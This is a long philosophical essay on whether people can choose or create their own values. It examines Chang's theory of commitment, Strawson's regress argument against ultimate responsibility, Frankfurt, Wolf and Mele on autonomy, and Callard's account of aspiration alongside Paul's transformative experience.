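Taylor's objection still allows a narrower kind of choice, between things that already matter. The philosopher Ruth Chang has built a theory on such cases. In *Making hard choices*, a 2026 interview in New Philosopher, she recalls that as a student she could not decide between law and philosophy. She went into law because it was safer and would relieve her parents, who were poor immigrants. She says she drifted into it without committing to it, and later committed herself to philosophy.

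Suppose a student in Chang's position thinks that law would give her more security and philosophy more intellectual satisfaction, and that neither career is better overall. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) sets out the small-improvement argument, which tests whether the two careers are equally good. Let *L* be the law career, *P* the philosophy career, and *L*+ the same law career with a slightly higher salary.

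1. *L* is neither better nor worse than *P*.
2. *L*+ is better than *L*.
3. *L*+ is not better than *P*.
4. If *L* and *P* were equally good, anything better than *L* would also be better than *P*. Then *L*+ would be better than *P*, which contradicts step 3.
5. So *L* is not better than *P*, not worse than *P*, and not exactly as good as *P*.

If careers in law and philosophy were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for one of them would settle the choice. It would probably not settle it for someone who has agonised over the two for months.

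However, perhaps one career is better and the student does not know which. A small pay rise would then leave her about as unsure as before. Chang answers with cases in which this kind of ignorance is unlikely. Someone who tries a lemon sorbet and an apple pie can tell whether one tastes better to her. She may find that neither does, even after she improves the pie with whipped cream. Chang thinks that many career choices are similar, and that even a god who knew every detail of both lives would not find either one better. The dessert example is convincing, but nobody can sample two careers side by side, so people will sometimes conclude that neither career is better when they do not know which one is.

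The small-improvement argument also leaves open whether the careers can be compared at all. Chang holds that they are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither better nor worse than each other, nor equal. Her argument in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), applied to the student, starts with a dismal career in philosophy that is clearly worse than a good one in law, and improves it a little at a time. No single small improvement seems enough to turn two comparable careers into incomparable ones, so a good career in philosophy must be comparable with law too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left. Even if Elson is right, the student's reasons may fail to settle her choice, and Chang's account of commitment depends mainly on that.

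### Creating a reason by committing to it

A person who cannot decide between chicken pot pie and roast squab can just pick one, and it would be odd to agonise. Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, points out that someone choosing between philosophy and the trapeze would reasonably keep deliberating, even if she were practically certain that she had weighed everything correctly. Chang thinks this is because she has stopped weighing the reasons she has and is deciding which reasons to give herself.

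Chang calls reasons *given* if they do not depend on the person's will, as when the pain of an experience is a reason to avoid it. When given reasons do not settle what to do, Chang thinks a person can create a new reason by taking something as a reason. The thrill of performing in a circus, for example, is already a given reason to join. If she also takes it as a reason, she creates an additional one, and she may then have most reason to join. She also helps to make herself someone who has most reason to live that way. Choosing what to have for dinner rarely shapes who a person is like this, though it might for a great chef.

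Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, extends this to love. Suppose a woman is casually seeing a man, Harry, who ends up in hospital. She regards his full bedpan as a matter for the nurses. If she had committed to him, she might see it as a reason to empty it herself. Chang compares commitment to making up a word and stipulating its meaning, which anyone can do alone. The commitment is not a promise, since Harry need not know about it. It also differs from a policy in Bratman's sense, because a person with such a policy only treats something as a reason, while Chang thinks a committed person makes it one.

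Commitment, in Chang's sense, is also different from love, which Frankfurt thought nobody can choose. Chang gives the example of a wife who despises her husband and has no desire to help him, but remains committed to him. If Chang is right, the wife has a special reason to look after him when he is ill, but it would be strange to say that his welfare is one of her final ends. A person who commits herself to something may get a reason to put it first without coming to care about it, and may have to wait for the caring to follow.

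### Whether people could create reasons at will

If people can create reasons by willing them, Cohen's Mafioso could apparently give himself a reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps. Chang replies that he cannot justify the shooting this way, because people can settle a choice by creating reasons only when their given reasons leave it open, and his given reasons are clearly against shooting. When given reasons do leave a choice open, she sees nothing wrong with creating reasons freely. For example, someone with no more reason to tie her shoelaces with one loop than with two could harmlessly give herself a reason for either.

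This answers the most serious version of the objection, but in a later paper Chang allows that the Mafioso may have more reason to shoot his rival after willing it than he had before, though never enough to justify it. She also imagines a woman, Jill, who is committed to a husband who beats her, and suggests that the commitment gives Jill less reason to leave him than she would otherwise have had. Jill may well find it harder to leave, but that could be a fact about her psychology. It is difficult to believe that her commitment gives her even a slight reason to stay.

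It is also unclear how an act of will could create a reason. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, grants that this power seems mysterious and argues that moral principles and social practices cannot adequately explain it. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, appeals to metaphysical grounding, in which one fact holds in virtue of another. The student would then have a reason to do philosophy in virtue of having willed it. Grounding describes the relation between the will and the reason, but sceptics will still ask why that relation should hold.

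Another difficulty is that a person can cancel such a reason by ceasing to will it. Chang accepts this, but says that someone can still have reasons to stay in a marriage, because the other spouse has come to rely on it and the original reasons for entering it may remain. This helps less when someone privately commits herself to writing a novel, because nobody is relying on her and her original reasons did not favour the novel over her other projects. If she stops willing it the first morning the writing goes badly, she has no more reason to continue than she had to begin. She might do better with a policy of the kind Bratman describes, which she could keep because she saw no good reason to reconsider.

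### How much people can choose

Taylor's objection rules out the idea that people choose all their values. The student could not have chosen to make his mother's grief matter, because if it had not mattered already, he would have had nothing to agonise about. But he might have chosen how much priority to give it. That is a choice about fundamental values, since two people who began with the same reasons could end up with different priorities. This view does not require all of Chang's theory, because someone who doubts that the will creates reasons can still accept that reasons sometimes permit more than one way of living.

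The meat-eater can't decide that the suffering of pigs is unimportant. She may be able to choose between strict vegetarianism and a life that includes meat at her grandmother's table, but only if her reasons leave both open. Whether they do is not up to her, and she has a motive for thinking they do because she would like to keep the recipes. Even if she is right, something about her will incline her towards one of these lives, and according to Galen Strawson, she did not ultimately choose that either.

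## The argument that no one can choose their own values

Whatever the meat-eater decides about her grandmother's table, something about her will have made one option more appealing, and she can ask where that came from. Her question starts the regress of origin, in which each choice of values depends on earlier ones. Philosophers debated a version of this regress in the seventeenth century, when they argued about whether people can will what they will.

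### Willing to will

In 1645 Thomas Hobbes and the Anglican bishop John Bramhall debated free will for the Marquess of Newcastle. Hobbes thought that a person who deliberates has a series of alternating appetites, and that her will is the last one before she acts. In Hobbes's view, if the meat-eater hesitates over a plate of stew and then picks up her fork, her will is the appetite to eat, and she is free if nothing outside her prevents her from acting on it. Pomona College's *Bramhall and Hobbes on Free Will* (2025) explains that Hobbes thought it absurd to say "I can will if I will" because he defined liberty as applying to actions, and he did not consider willing an action.

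That argument depends on Hobbes's definitions, but he also gave one about causes in *A Letter About Liberty and Necessity*. Nothing begins by itself, he argued, so when a man comes to want something he did not want before, the cause is not his will but "something else not in his own disposing". But a person's own actions can be among the causes. If the meat-eater avoids meat for a year and her appetite for it fades, she helped cause the change. Hobbes could answer that she avoided meat because of an earlier appetite, which had its own cause, and that the series eventually reaches causes she had no part in. This is the regress of origin, and it is compatible with her having helped to change what she wants.

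Another bishop, whose comments appeared with the letter in 1676, replied that people do have power over their wills, since a man can make his last will and testament in earnest and change it later. Hobbes could say that the man changes it because of a new appetite, which also has a cause. The bishop had a stronger argument when he denied that whatever has a cause must be necessary. But this doesn't show how a person could choose her own values, because she wouldn't have chosen an appetite that arose by chance either.

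Bramhall objected that asking for advice would be pointless if causes had already settled what a person would do. But advice can be one of those causes, and so can an argument about what pigs feel. He also objected that punishing people for what they could not help would be unjust. Hobbes answered that punishment protects society and deters others. This explains why punishment is useful, but not why anyone deserves it.

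In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), John Locke argued that if an act of will were free only when it depended on another act of will, that one would need another, and so on without end. He still thought people had a good deal of control. A drunkard may know that drink is ruining him and go to the tavern anyway, because he is uneasy without his companions, but Locke thought people can usually put off acting on a desire while they examine it. He called this power "the source of all liberty". He also thought that people could come to enjoy things they had been indifferent to, such as bread or tobacco, through practice.

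Locke added the power to suspend desire in his second edition. According to Walsh's *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*, readers have disagreed ever since about whether Locke thought anything causes a person to use this power. If the drunkard stops to think because he cares about his health, he relies on a concern he already had. If nothing causes him to stop, he is lucky that he did. He may stay out of the tavern in either case, but he has not created his own values.

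Leibniz, in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (Jonathan Bennett's 2005 version), agreed with Locke that willing to will would go on forever. He added that people cannot will or believe whatever they want to, but they can act now so that they later have the will or belief they would like today. He thought they do this constantly, and mostly without realising it, when they seek out friends and books that favour one side and ignore those that favour the other. This may corrupt them as easily as improve them. He recommended doing it on purpose, as when a lover goes on a voyage to get over an attachment or someone with a dangerous interest takes up gardening instead.

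In his 1839 *Prize Essay on the Freedom of the Will*, Arthur Schopenhauer accepted that people are free to act as they will but denied that they are free in what they will. He also thought that a person's character is inborn and constant, so a man who seems to reform has only learned better ways of getting what he always wanted. This does not follow from his point about willing, because a trait can change without anyone choosing to change it, as a child's height does.

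Schopenhauer nevertheless believed in a deeper freedom, which belongs to a person's innermost being and does not depend on outside causes. Immanuel Kant had earlier held that people must create their own characters, because otherwise they could be neither good nor evil. Galen Strawson (2026), in *Freedom and Commitment*, replies that Kant could believe in this self-creation only by placing it in a realm he admitted nobody can understand. Strawson thinks self-creation is impossible in any realm, whether or not every event there has a cause.

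### Strawson's Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, set out what he called the Basic Argument, which concerns "true" or ultimate responsibility. Someone who had this kind of responsibility could, at least in principle, deserve eternal torment in hell or eternal bliss in heaven. Strawson used heaven and hell only to show how strong the idea is, and noted that many atheists believe they are responsible in this way. In a slightly shortened form, his argument is:

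1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she values.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in some crucial mental respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She can make a reasoned choice of this kind only if she already has some principles to choose by, such as preferences, values or ideals.
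5. To be ultimately responsible for the result, she must also be ultimately responsible for those principles, so she must have chosen them by still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.
7. So nobody is ultimately responsible for how she is or for what she does.

Suppose the meat-eater gives up meat out of compassion, and that she became more compassionate by working at an animal shelter. Something must have led her to work there and to respond as she did. It may have been an earlier change she made in herself, but she made the first such change because of her genes and upbringing.

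Chance does not make it possible to choose one's own values. The philosopher Robert Kane thought that people partly form their own characters when they struggle with a hard choice whose outcome is not determined. For example, a woman who finds a wallet may be torn between keeping it and returning it. If she returns it, and her character and motives did not guarantee that she would, Kane would say she has helped to form her own character. Strawson asks why she was not merely lucky, since her existing character shaped her effort and she did not control the part left to chance.

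Strawson also argues that the regress would remain even if a person had a self that was separate from her character and could decide independently of it. This self would decide as it did because of how it was, and she would have to be responsible for that too.

Strawson admits that hardly anyone can believe his conclusion while making a choice. In his example, someone is about to spend her last ten-pound note on a cake when she sees a person collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. What she does next seems completely up to her, even if she thinks her decision has causes. Many people suppose that being fully aware of a choice is enough to make them responsible for it. Strawson replies that her awareness, and whatever she does with it, also depend on the way she is.

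### The premise that carries the argument

The steps about choosing are hard to fault if choosing one's values means choosing all of them for reasons. But they would not be very disturbing on their own. A woman who chooses a house according to her taste has still chosen the house, even though she did not choose her taste. Similarly, the meat-eater can choose to make animal welfare a priority out of a compassion she did not choose. Her choice seems inadequate only if she has to be responsible for everything it depends on.

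Step 2 introduces that demand, and Strawson says his opponents must reject it. The demand is persuasive for the kind of responsibility he describes, since it is hard to see how God could justly torture someone forever for acts that came from a nature she did not give herself. It is less persuasive for ordinary kinds of responsibility, such as owing a friend an apology.

Some real cases seem to support step 2 but do not prove it. If a brain tumour makes a gentle man violent, people excuse him, seemingly because he did not bring the change on himself. But the tumour may also have made him unable to control his anger or think clearly, and his attacks may horrify him. People could be excusing him for these reasons, so the case does not show that someone is excused just because he did not create a trait. If that were enough, everyone would have an excuse for everything.

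Compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes, reject step 2. They say that someone is responsible when she acts without constraints such as threats, compulsions or hypnotic commands. Strawson answers that this kind of responsibility could never justify heaven or hell. Many compatibilists agree, but they think no kind could, so they see no reason to worry about responsibility in that stronger sense. Strawson thinks the stronger sense is central to how most people understand guilt and punishment. The two sides may agree about what people can do but disagree about how much the limits matter.

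### Making a trait and taking responsibility for it

Aristotle thought that people help to form their characters through their voluntary actions, and he called people "part-causes" of their characters in a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Frankfurt quotes in his Tanner Lectures. A man who repeatedly gives in to his temper becomes bad-tempered, and Aristotle held him responsible for the result even if he can no longer help it, just as someone who throws a stone is responsible for throwing it though he cannot get it back.

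This doesn't give Strawson the ultimate responsibility he asks for. The man's first outbursts came from a temperament and an upbringing that he did not choose, and he can be part of the cause even if the rest came from elsewhere. But Aristotle can explain why a man who spent years picking fights has more to answer for than one who became irritable after a head injury, which is a difference that people care about.

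Frankfurt thought Aristotle was wrong to emphasise how people's traits arose. He held that a person becomes responsible for her character by *taking* responsibility for it, which she does by identifying with certain traits, whether or not she produced them. Adoptive parents likewise take responsibility for a child they did not produce, and they are as responsible for her as any other parents.

But taking responsibility for a trait can be much less deliberate than adopting a child. Frankfurt says that people accept some of their attitudes in "weary resignation" and that identification is normal and usually happens without effort or notice. A woman who has always been envious and has never thought much about it may count as having taken responsibility for her envy. This makes his view realistic but the word "taking" somewhat misleading.

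Frankfurt also says that a person can stop being responsible for still having a trait by renouncing it and conscientiously struggling against it. Suppose the man who spent years picking fights does this, but then loses control and hits a stranger. On Frankfurt's view, he is responsible for having developed his temper, but not for still having it or for the blow. The stranger could reasonably disagree, because although the man's efforts count in his favour, he made himself dangerous, and that seems to affect what he owes the person he hit. So how a trait came about can matter even after someone has rejected it.

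Strawson would add that whether a person takes responsibility for a trait or renounces it depends on how she already is. That is true, but Frankfurt does not claim that she is ultimately responsible. He thinks what she does with her traits now matters more than how she got them, and the regress about where they came from does not refute that.

### JoJo and the ability to see what is good

Susan Wolf thought that a person could identify with his values completely and still not be responsible for acting on them. In "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), she described JoJo, the favourite son of a brutal dictator. JoJo goes everywhere with his father as a child, admires him and grows up to be like him. As an adult, he has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this kind of person, he answers that he does.

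By Frankfurt's standards, JoJo's cruelty is fully his own. Wolf doubted that he was responsible for it, because his upbringing had left him unable to see that it was wrong. In her view, responsible people must be able to recognise what is good and correct themselves accordingly, but they need not have created themselves, since nobody has. This directly answers step 2. A woman whose parents taught her to be kind did not choose her values any more than JoJo chose his, but she can notice when she has been unfair and change how she behaves.

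Strawson could reply that having this ability is a matter of luck. Wolf can accept that, because she is explaining a difference between people that exists whether or not luck produced it. A sighted person is better able to avoid a collision than a blind person, even though neither chose their eyesight.

It is harder to know whether someone lacks the ability or merely fails to use it. JoJo hears his prisoners beg, and some children of cruel parents reject what they grew up with, so perhaps he could have understood if he had paid attention. Wolf's view also implies that the more corrupted someone is, the less responsible he is. She accepted that people, such as slave owners of the 1850s, may be less than fully responsible when their societies strongly encouraged what they did. Many people would resist that conclusion, especially if they thought the slave owners had a strong interest in not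 examining slavery too closely.

JoJo's case also shows that a person's values can be his own without his being to blame for acting on them. His cruelty is part of his character, as his victims would rightly say, whereas the unwilling addict's craving is a foreign impulse. Wolf's condition concerns whether JoJo could have come to value something better.

### Two professors with the same values

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagined two equally gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely long hours because she values philosophy above almost everything else, a value she acquired in an ordinary way. Beth cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he has a team secretly study Ann and brainwash Beth, giving her Ann's values and removing any of her old ones that would compete. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, wholeheartedly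 approves of her devotion to philosophy.

Frankfurt would have to say that Beth's devotion is as much her own as Ann's is, because their desires now have the same structure. He accepted such consequences. Circumstances beyond people's control form everyone's character, and he thought that a person could be responsible for what she did with a new character even if a manipulator had given it to her. Mele thought that Beth's devotion was not her own, because the brainwashers had bypassed her ability to assess her values and left her practically unable to shed the new ones.

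John Christman also thought that history matters, but in a 1991 paper he proposed a different test. On his account, a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist the way it developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. She must also be able to reflect on it without self-deception or anything that disables her judgement. Beth would certainly have resisted if she had known what the dean was planning. It matters that the test is about her reaction at the time, because if she learned the truth today, she might be grateful only because of the values the brainwashers gave her.

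*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt and Bratman as structural theorists, who look at how a person's attitudes fit together, and Mele and Christman as procedural theorists, who look at how she came to have them. The day after the brainwashing, the procedural view seems clearly right. If Beth cancels a holiday with her oldest friend in order to work, the friend will blame the dean more than Beth. The view seems less clearly right ten years later, if Beth has learned what happened, thought about it carefully and kept her new life. She judges that life by values the dean gave her, but most people also judge their upbringing by values they got from it.

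Childhood is a general problem for historical theories, because parents give their children values before the children can assess any. Mele could say that this does not bypass a child's ability to assess her values, because she does not have one yet. But someone who implanted fixed and unalterable values in a newborn would not bypass it either, and the result would be at least as troubling as what happened to Beth. The important difference seems to be that a good upbringing leaves the child able to reconsider what her parents taught her. That is a fact about what she can do as an adult, so a plausible historical theory may need a condition similar to Wolf's.

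By Strawson's argument, neither Ann nor Beth is ultimately responsible for her values, but there is still an important difference between them. Ann could have lost interest in philosophy if it had disappointed her, and she presumably had chances to find out whether it would. The dean took away Beth's chance to decide based on what she cared about at the time. He wronged her by doing so, even if nobody in the story is ultimately responsible for their own values.

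*Disputing Autonomy* objects that both kinds of theory treat autonomy as a metaphysical fact about a person, when people claim it, dispute it and settle it in their dealings with one another. Suppose Beth's sister asks a court to have the brainwashing reversed and Beth refuses. The judge might agree that the dean did something terrible and still decide that nobody may alter Beth's mind again against her wishes. The judge would consider how her values arose when deciding what the dean owes her, and her present wishes when deciding what anyone may do to her now, so a single verdict about whether the values are "really" hers would not settle both questions.

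### How far people can still change

Strawson says that people can change how they are in certain respects, though he remarks that North Americans tend to exaggerate this and Europeans perhaps underestimate it. He also allows that a person can be *proximally* responsible for an influence on her actions, because she helped to bring it about, without being ultimately responsible for it. The woman who became more compassionate by working at a shelter did something that a woman who stayed at home did not, though neither chose her starting point.

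The regress also does not imply that people must keep the values they started with. Suppose a boy's parents teach him to obey his father and to be honest. When he is older, his honesty makes him admit that his father treats people badly, and he stops thinking that he owes him obedience. Later he sees that he has hurt people by always telling them exactly what he thinks, and he comes to value kindness more than frankness. At each stage he relied on something he already cared about, and he did not choose his first values. But he now rejects one of them and gives less weight to the other.

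In this example, he already cared enough about kindness for it to correct his honesty. If every change in values needs support from an existing value, it is hard to explain how anyone could deliberately come to value something entirely new. Agnes Callard answers that people can work towards a value they have only begun to grasp.

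## Values as things learned by trying to acquire them

The boy who stopped obeying his father used one of his existing values to judge another. The American philosopher Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the book *Aspiration*, that nobody can acquire a fundamentally new value this way. Callard turns Strawson's regress into a dilemma. If a new value follows from the ones a person already has, she has only worked out what they imply. If it does not follow from them, she acquired it by accident or through someone else's influence, so she did not bring about the change herself.

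Callard uses only letters to illustrate this, but a concrete case might be a man who despises golf and discovers that his firm promotes people who play it. If he takes it up merely to get promoted, his ends have not changed. If he comes to value golf, his wish for promotion does not explain why, because he could have given up on promotion instead. If he wanted promotion more than he disliked golf, he was following priorities he already had. If he had no such priorities, he chose at random, and he is merely lucky if the result is good.

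Callard thinks this misdescribes how adults come to love food, politics or philosophy. Someone who happens to live in Osaka may eat so well there that he becomes interested in cooking. His time in Osaka explains his initial interest, but not the years he then spends learning to tell a good broth from a better one. He also need not have held any earlier value that committed him to caring about broth. He had an inkling of a value and worked to grasp it better. Callard calls this work *aspiration*.

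### Giving up vegetarianism and taking up classics

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, compares two changes from her own life. In one, she was visiting relatives in Hungary and decided that refusing their meat dishes made her a bad guest. She gave up vegetarianism and, because she thought a good guest enjoys what she is offered, also tried to like meat. She calls this *self-cultivation* because she already valued hospitality and could see exactly what she would gain. A meat-eater who trained away her taste for meat out of a compassion she already had would be doing the same thing.

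When Callard began a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she hoped for a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was learning what was good about being a classicist while becoming one, and she wanted to care about the texts for their own sake.

This takes work because, as Watson came to accept, valuing something is more than judging it good. Callard follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who held that a person who values something also responds to it emotionally, treats it as a source of reasons and feels that these responses are justified.

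For the same reason, she doubts that people can create values by endorsing them, as the theories of Frankfurt, Korsgaard or Watson might allow. Suppose a woman values her career, her friends and her appearance, and asks whether she should value her appearance. If she consults all three values, she relies partly on the one she is questioning. She can set her appearance aside and ask what someone who cared only about career and friends ought to value, but she is not that person. Or she can ask whether her values fit together and conclude that she ought to care less about how she looks, but she may still care as much as before.

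A second-order desire does not fill the gap. If she wants to want classical music in order to impress a client, she is cultivating herself to further her career. If she wants it because music is worth loving, her wish depends on a value she does not yet appreciate. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) quotes Callard's view that the reason for having such higher-order desires "is once again the intrinsic value of music". Callard therefore looks for an explanation in how people respond to a value they only partly grasp.

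### A student who does not yet love music

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. The student's interest begins before she has much control over it, perhaps at a concert that affected her more than she expected. If someone asks why she enrolled, "because music is valuable" sounds hollow, since she does not yet appreciate its value, and "to get a good grade" leaves something out. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names her Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad, who also wants a good grade but, unlike Jane, would be happy to get it without coming to appreciate music.

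Halfway through the term, Jane has to listen to a symphony. She promises herself chocolate if she keeps going, imagines making an entrance at a concert hall and pinches herself to stay awake. She arranges to meet a friend at the next concert so that she can't skip it to see a film. Someone who loved music wouldn't need to do any of this. Jane also wants her teacher's approval, and she keeps checking whether her mind has wandered, which partly distracts her from the music.

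Callard says that Jane is acting on a *proleptic reason*, meaning one that anticipates a value she cannot yet fully appreciate. It combines something that appeals to her now, such as the grade, with the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds. Callard insists that these form a single reason. If Jane mentioned only the value of music, she would be pretending to love it more than she does, and if she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. If she had both as separate reasons, she would already love music, and it would be strange for her to take a music appreciation class. Callard (2016) adds in *Proleptic Reasons* that a person with such a reason knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Callard concludes that people can have reason to do things that they could not work out from their present desires.

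As the months pass, Jane begins to hear how two performances of the same piece differ, and she needs less chocolate. Eventually she has a season ticket, minds missing a concert and plays her favourite pieces to her children. She can now say this is what she was after all along, although she could not have said so when she enrolled.

While she is learning, Jane is divided between the way she hears music now and the way she is trying to hear it. In *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?*, Payne (2026) sees this division as a problem for Frankfurt, who thought that loving oneself means loving wholeheartedly whatever one loves. Aspirants are not wholehearted, so by Frankfurt's standard they do not love themselves, even though trying to become someone who cares about more things seems a good way to love oneself. Frankfurt could answer that Jane may be wholehearted about learning to love music while her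 feelings about the music are still mixed. That answer works for Jane, who has little to lose, but it is less convincing for another of Callard's cases, a wife who wants to love her husband again but feels she can keep her self-respect only by withholding affection.

### Living up to a later self

Callard argues that in aspiration, the later self sets the standards for the earlier one. Jane cannot set standards for the music lover she hopes to become, because that person will understand music better than she does. She looks up to her later self and tries to live up to her. Most other accounts of self-change put the earlier self in charge. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, compared taking up a goal to making a promise that binds the person later.

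This is how Callard escapes the dilemma. An acquired value has to be new, but it also has to be connected to the person's earlier condition, or it would be an accident. Those requirements conflict only if later values must get their authority from earlier ones. Philosophers often compare the self to a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea. Callard accepts the comparison but points out that the crew need not replace each plank with a similar one, so they could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship.

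Jane's present beliefs and desires make her go to the concert. Her later self doesn't cause her to go, but only provides the standard for judging whether those beliefs and desires were on the right track. Callard argues that the value of music could not provide this standard without the later self, because pinching oneself to stay awake is a sign of *not* appreciating music. The pinching counts as a response to music's value only because Jane does it in order to listen, one day, without pinching.

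Even so, Jane can use her idea of a music lover only to judge whether she is getting closer to loving music, not to decide whether to love music or golf. If she had become a devoted golfer who thought concerts a waste of an evening, she would have approved of her history just as warmly. Callard's account can answer that question only if music is worth loving. Katsafanas also notices that Callard's aspirants always have other people to imitate. Someone who tried to see the value in something nobody else valued would have no teacher to correct her, and her later self would not exist yet to do so.

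Aspiration does not give people the ultimate responsibility that Strawson was arguing about either. Callard accepts that aspiration starts before the aspirant is in control. Jane did not choose to be affected by that first concert, and another woman might have been unmoved by it. But she did a great deal on purpose afterwards, and she ended up with a final end that nothing in her earlier values required.

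### Choices whose results nobody can imagine

The American philosopher L. A. Paul is less hopeful about how much people can learn in advance. In *Transformative experience* (2014), she argues that someone facing a life-changing choice can know very little about what her future will be like for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, transformative experiences teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and alter her core preferences and goals.

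An experience can teach someone something new without changing what she wants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of durian, a fruit that people describe as smelling of dead rats. Someone who has only heard that description does not know what durian tastes like or whether she would like it, but trying it is unlikely to change her life. Having a child may both teach her something she could not have imagined and change what she wants. Paul also imagines someone who gets the chance to become a vampire. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains that Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because this person cannot know how good being a vampire would seem to her, and becoming one might change the values by which she would judge it.

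The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) had written about such choices earlier. *Big Decisions* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. The large decisions include emigrating, marrying and having children. A person is *opting* when she knowingly makes a choice that will change her. She is *converting* when her outlook changes dramatically, as in a religious conversion, and *drifting* when she takes one small step after another without noticing where they lead. A woman might opt to emigrate, or she might drift into it by taking a six-month job abroad, renewing it four times, and finding that she no longer feels at home in her own country.

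According to Callard, Ullmann-Margalit thought that a person who opts has two sets of reasons, one from before the change and one from after it, and that favouring either would be arbitrary. She did not call such people irrational, because she doubted that there was a rational way to opt that they had failed to follow. Paul allows one solution, that a person might have a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that this preference would be as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child, whereas people usually want one of these in particular.

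According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption in both accounts that a person deliberates, makes a single decision to be changed, and is then changed. *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason, 2019) explains that Callard thinks such a decision comes in the middle of a longer process. Before having a child, people spend time with other people's children, ask questions and imagine themselves as parents. By the time they decide, they already have part of the outlook they are trying to acquire.

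This fits the music class better than it fits parenthood. Jane can drop the class, and loving music is probably a fuller version of what she felt at the first concert. Wolfson points out that a babysitter, unlike a parent, can go home, and that many parents say they changed the moment they first saw their child. Someone may aspire to be a parent for years and still be changed by the birth in ways she had not prepared for, so Callard and Paul can both be partly right about her.

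### Whether curiosity would do

Katsafanas accepts that people deliberately acquire new values but doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do it. He used to detest running. He liked being outdoors, having a challenge and clearing his head, so he set out to enjoy the running too. It became easier, he noticed things about it that he had missed, and he came to love it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though they changed as he did. He also doesn't think that reasons combining in odd ways makes them a new kind of reason. A good tennis player wants both to face strong opponents and to win, and that combination is different from just wanting a hard life or wanting to beat children.

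Wolfson thinks that Jane's reasons are simpler still. She is interested in music, she can tell that other people get more out of it than she does, and she wants to know what they are hearing. She already has a partial grasp of its value, and people often act without a complete idea of what they are after. We don't find it mysterious, for example, when someone orders liver and onions for the first time without knowing how they taste.

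Callard answers that curiosity is limited by what a person thinks there is to find out. A first-year student does not arrive with a physicist's questions, because learning to ask them is part of learning physics. Callard allows that a person's curiosity could grow and change as they satisfied it, but thinks this would just be aspiration under another name. Little disagreement remains at this point. Katsafanas and Wolfson seem right that proleptic reasons are not a new kind of reason, since "I can tell there is more to this than I can hear" is an ordinary thing to think and explains why Jane enrolled. But this does not show that the dilemma holds. Katsafanas's love of running was new, it did not follow from his liking for fresh air, and he brought it about on purpose. His example therefore counts against the assumption that a change is a person's own work only if it follows from what they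 valued before.

Wolfson also has a less flattering explanation of Jane. As Callard describes her, she gets so little pleasure from music that she may not be interested in it at all. Perhaps she believes that cultivated people love music and feels guilty that she does not. She would then have a strong second-order desire, but it would be about herself. Which account is right depends on the student. If a student found out that none of the people she admires can stand Mahler, she would be relieved and could stop if she had been moved by guilt, but she would still want to understand the music if she had heard something in it.

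### Telling aspiration from indoctrination

People cannot always tell what they are doing as they do it. Thomason describes someone in a yoga class who is unsure whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. A person may work at preferring kale to doughnuts because she wants to be healthy, or because she thinks she is supposed to want that. Her friends may be no better than she is at telling which.

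The worry is greater when other people are trying to change her. A recruit to a cult can look a lot like Jane. Something moved him at his first meeting, he believes his understanding is defective, and he forces himself through dull sessions because people he admires seem to get so much out of them. His teachers can say that any doubts only show how far he has to go, which is close to what Callard's aspirant already believes about herself. He may be grateful years later, but his gratitude would prove as little as Beth's would if she thanked her dean.

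In Callard's account of teaching, parents and primary schools may decide what is good for a child, but treating a university student that way would be disrespectful, because discovering the meaning of what she learns is up to her. She relies on her teachers, but less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. Callard's best teacher would listen to her answer, stare at her and say "Another sentence", and Callard would find that she had one.

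These differences are useful because a person can check them before she understands the value. Jane can ask whether her teacher wants her to form her own opinions, whether she could leave without losing her friends, and whether anyone would accept it if she concluded that classical music was not for her. But the answers do not settle whether someone is aspiring or being indoctrinated. A skilful propagandist can produce followers who pass these tests because they no longer need supervision, and some monks who knowingly promise lifelong obedience would fail them without having been indoctrinated.

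### Gangsters and people who give up

Callard argues in *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of *Aspiration*, that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiring means learning to see the value in something and there is no value in being a gangster. Someone who joins a gang may be *ambitious*, which for Callard means making large changes in the world without learning anything new about why they are worth making. He gets more of the money and power he already wanted.

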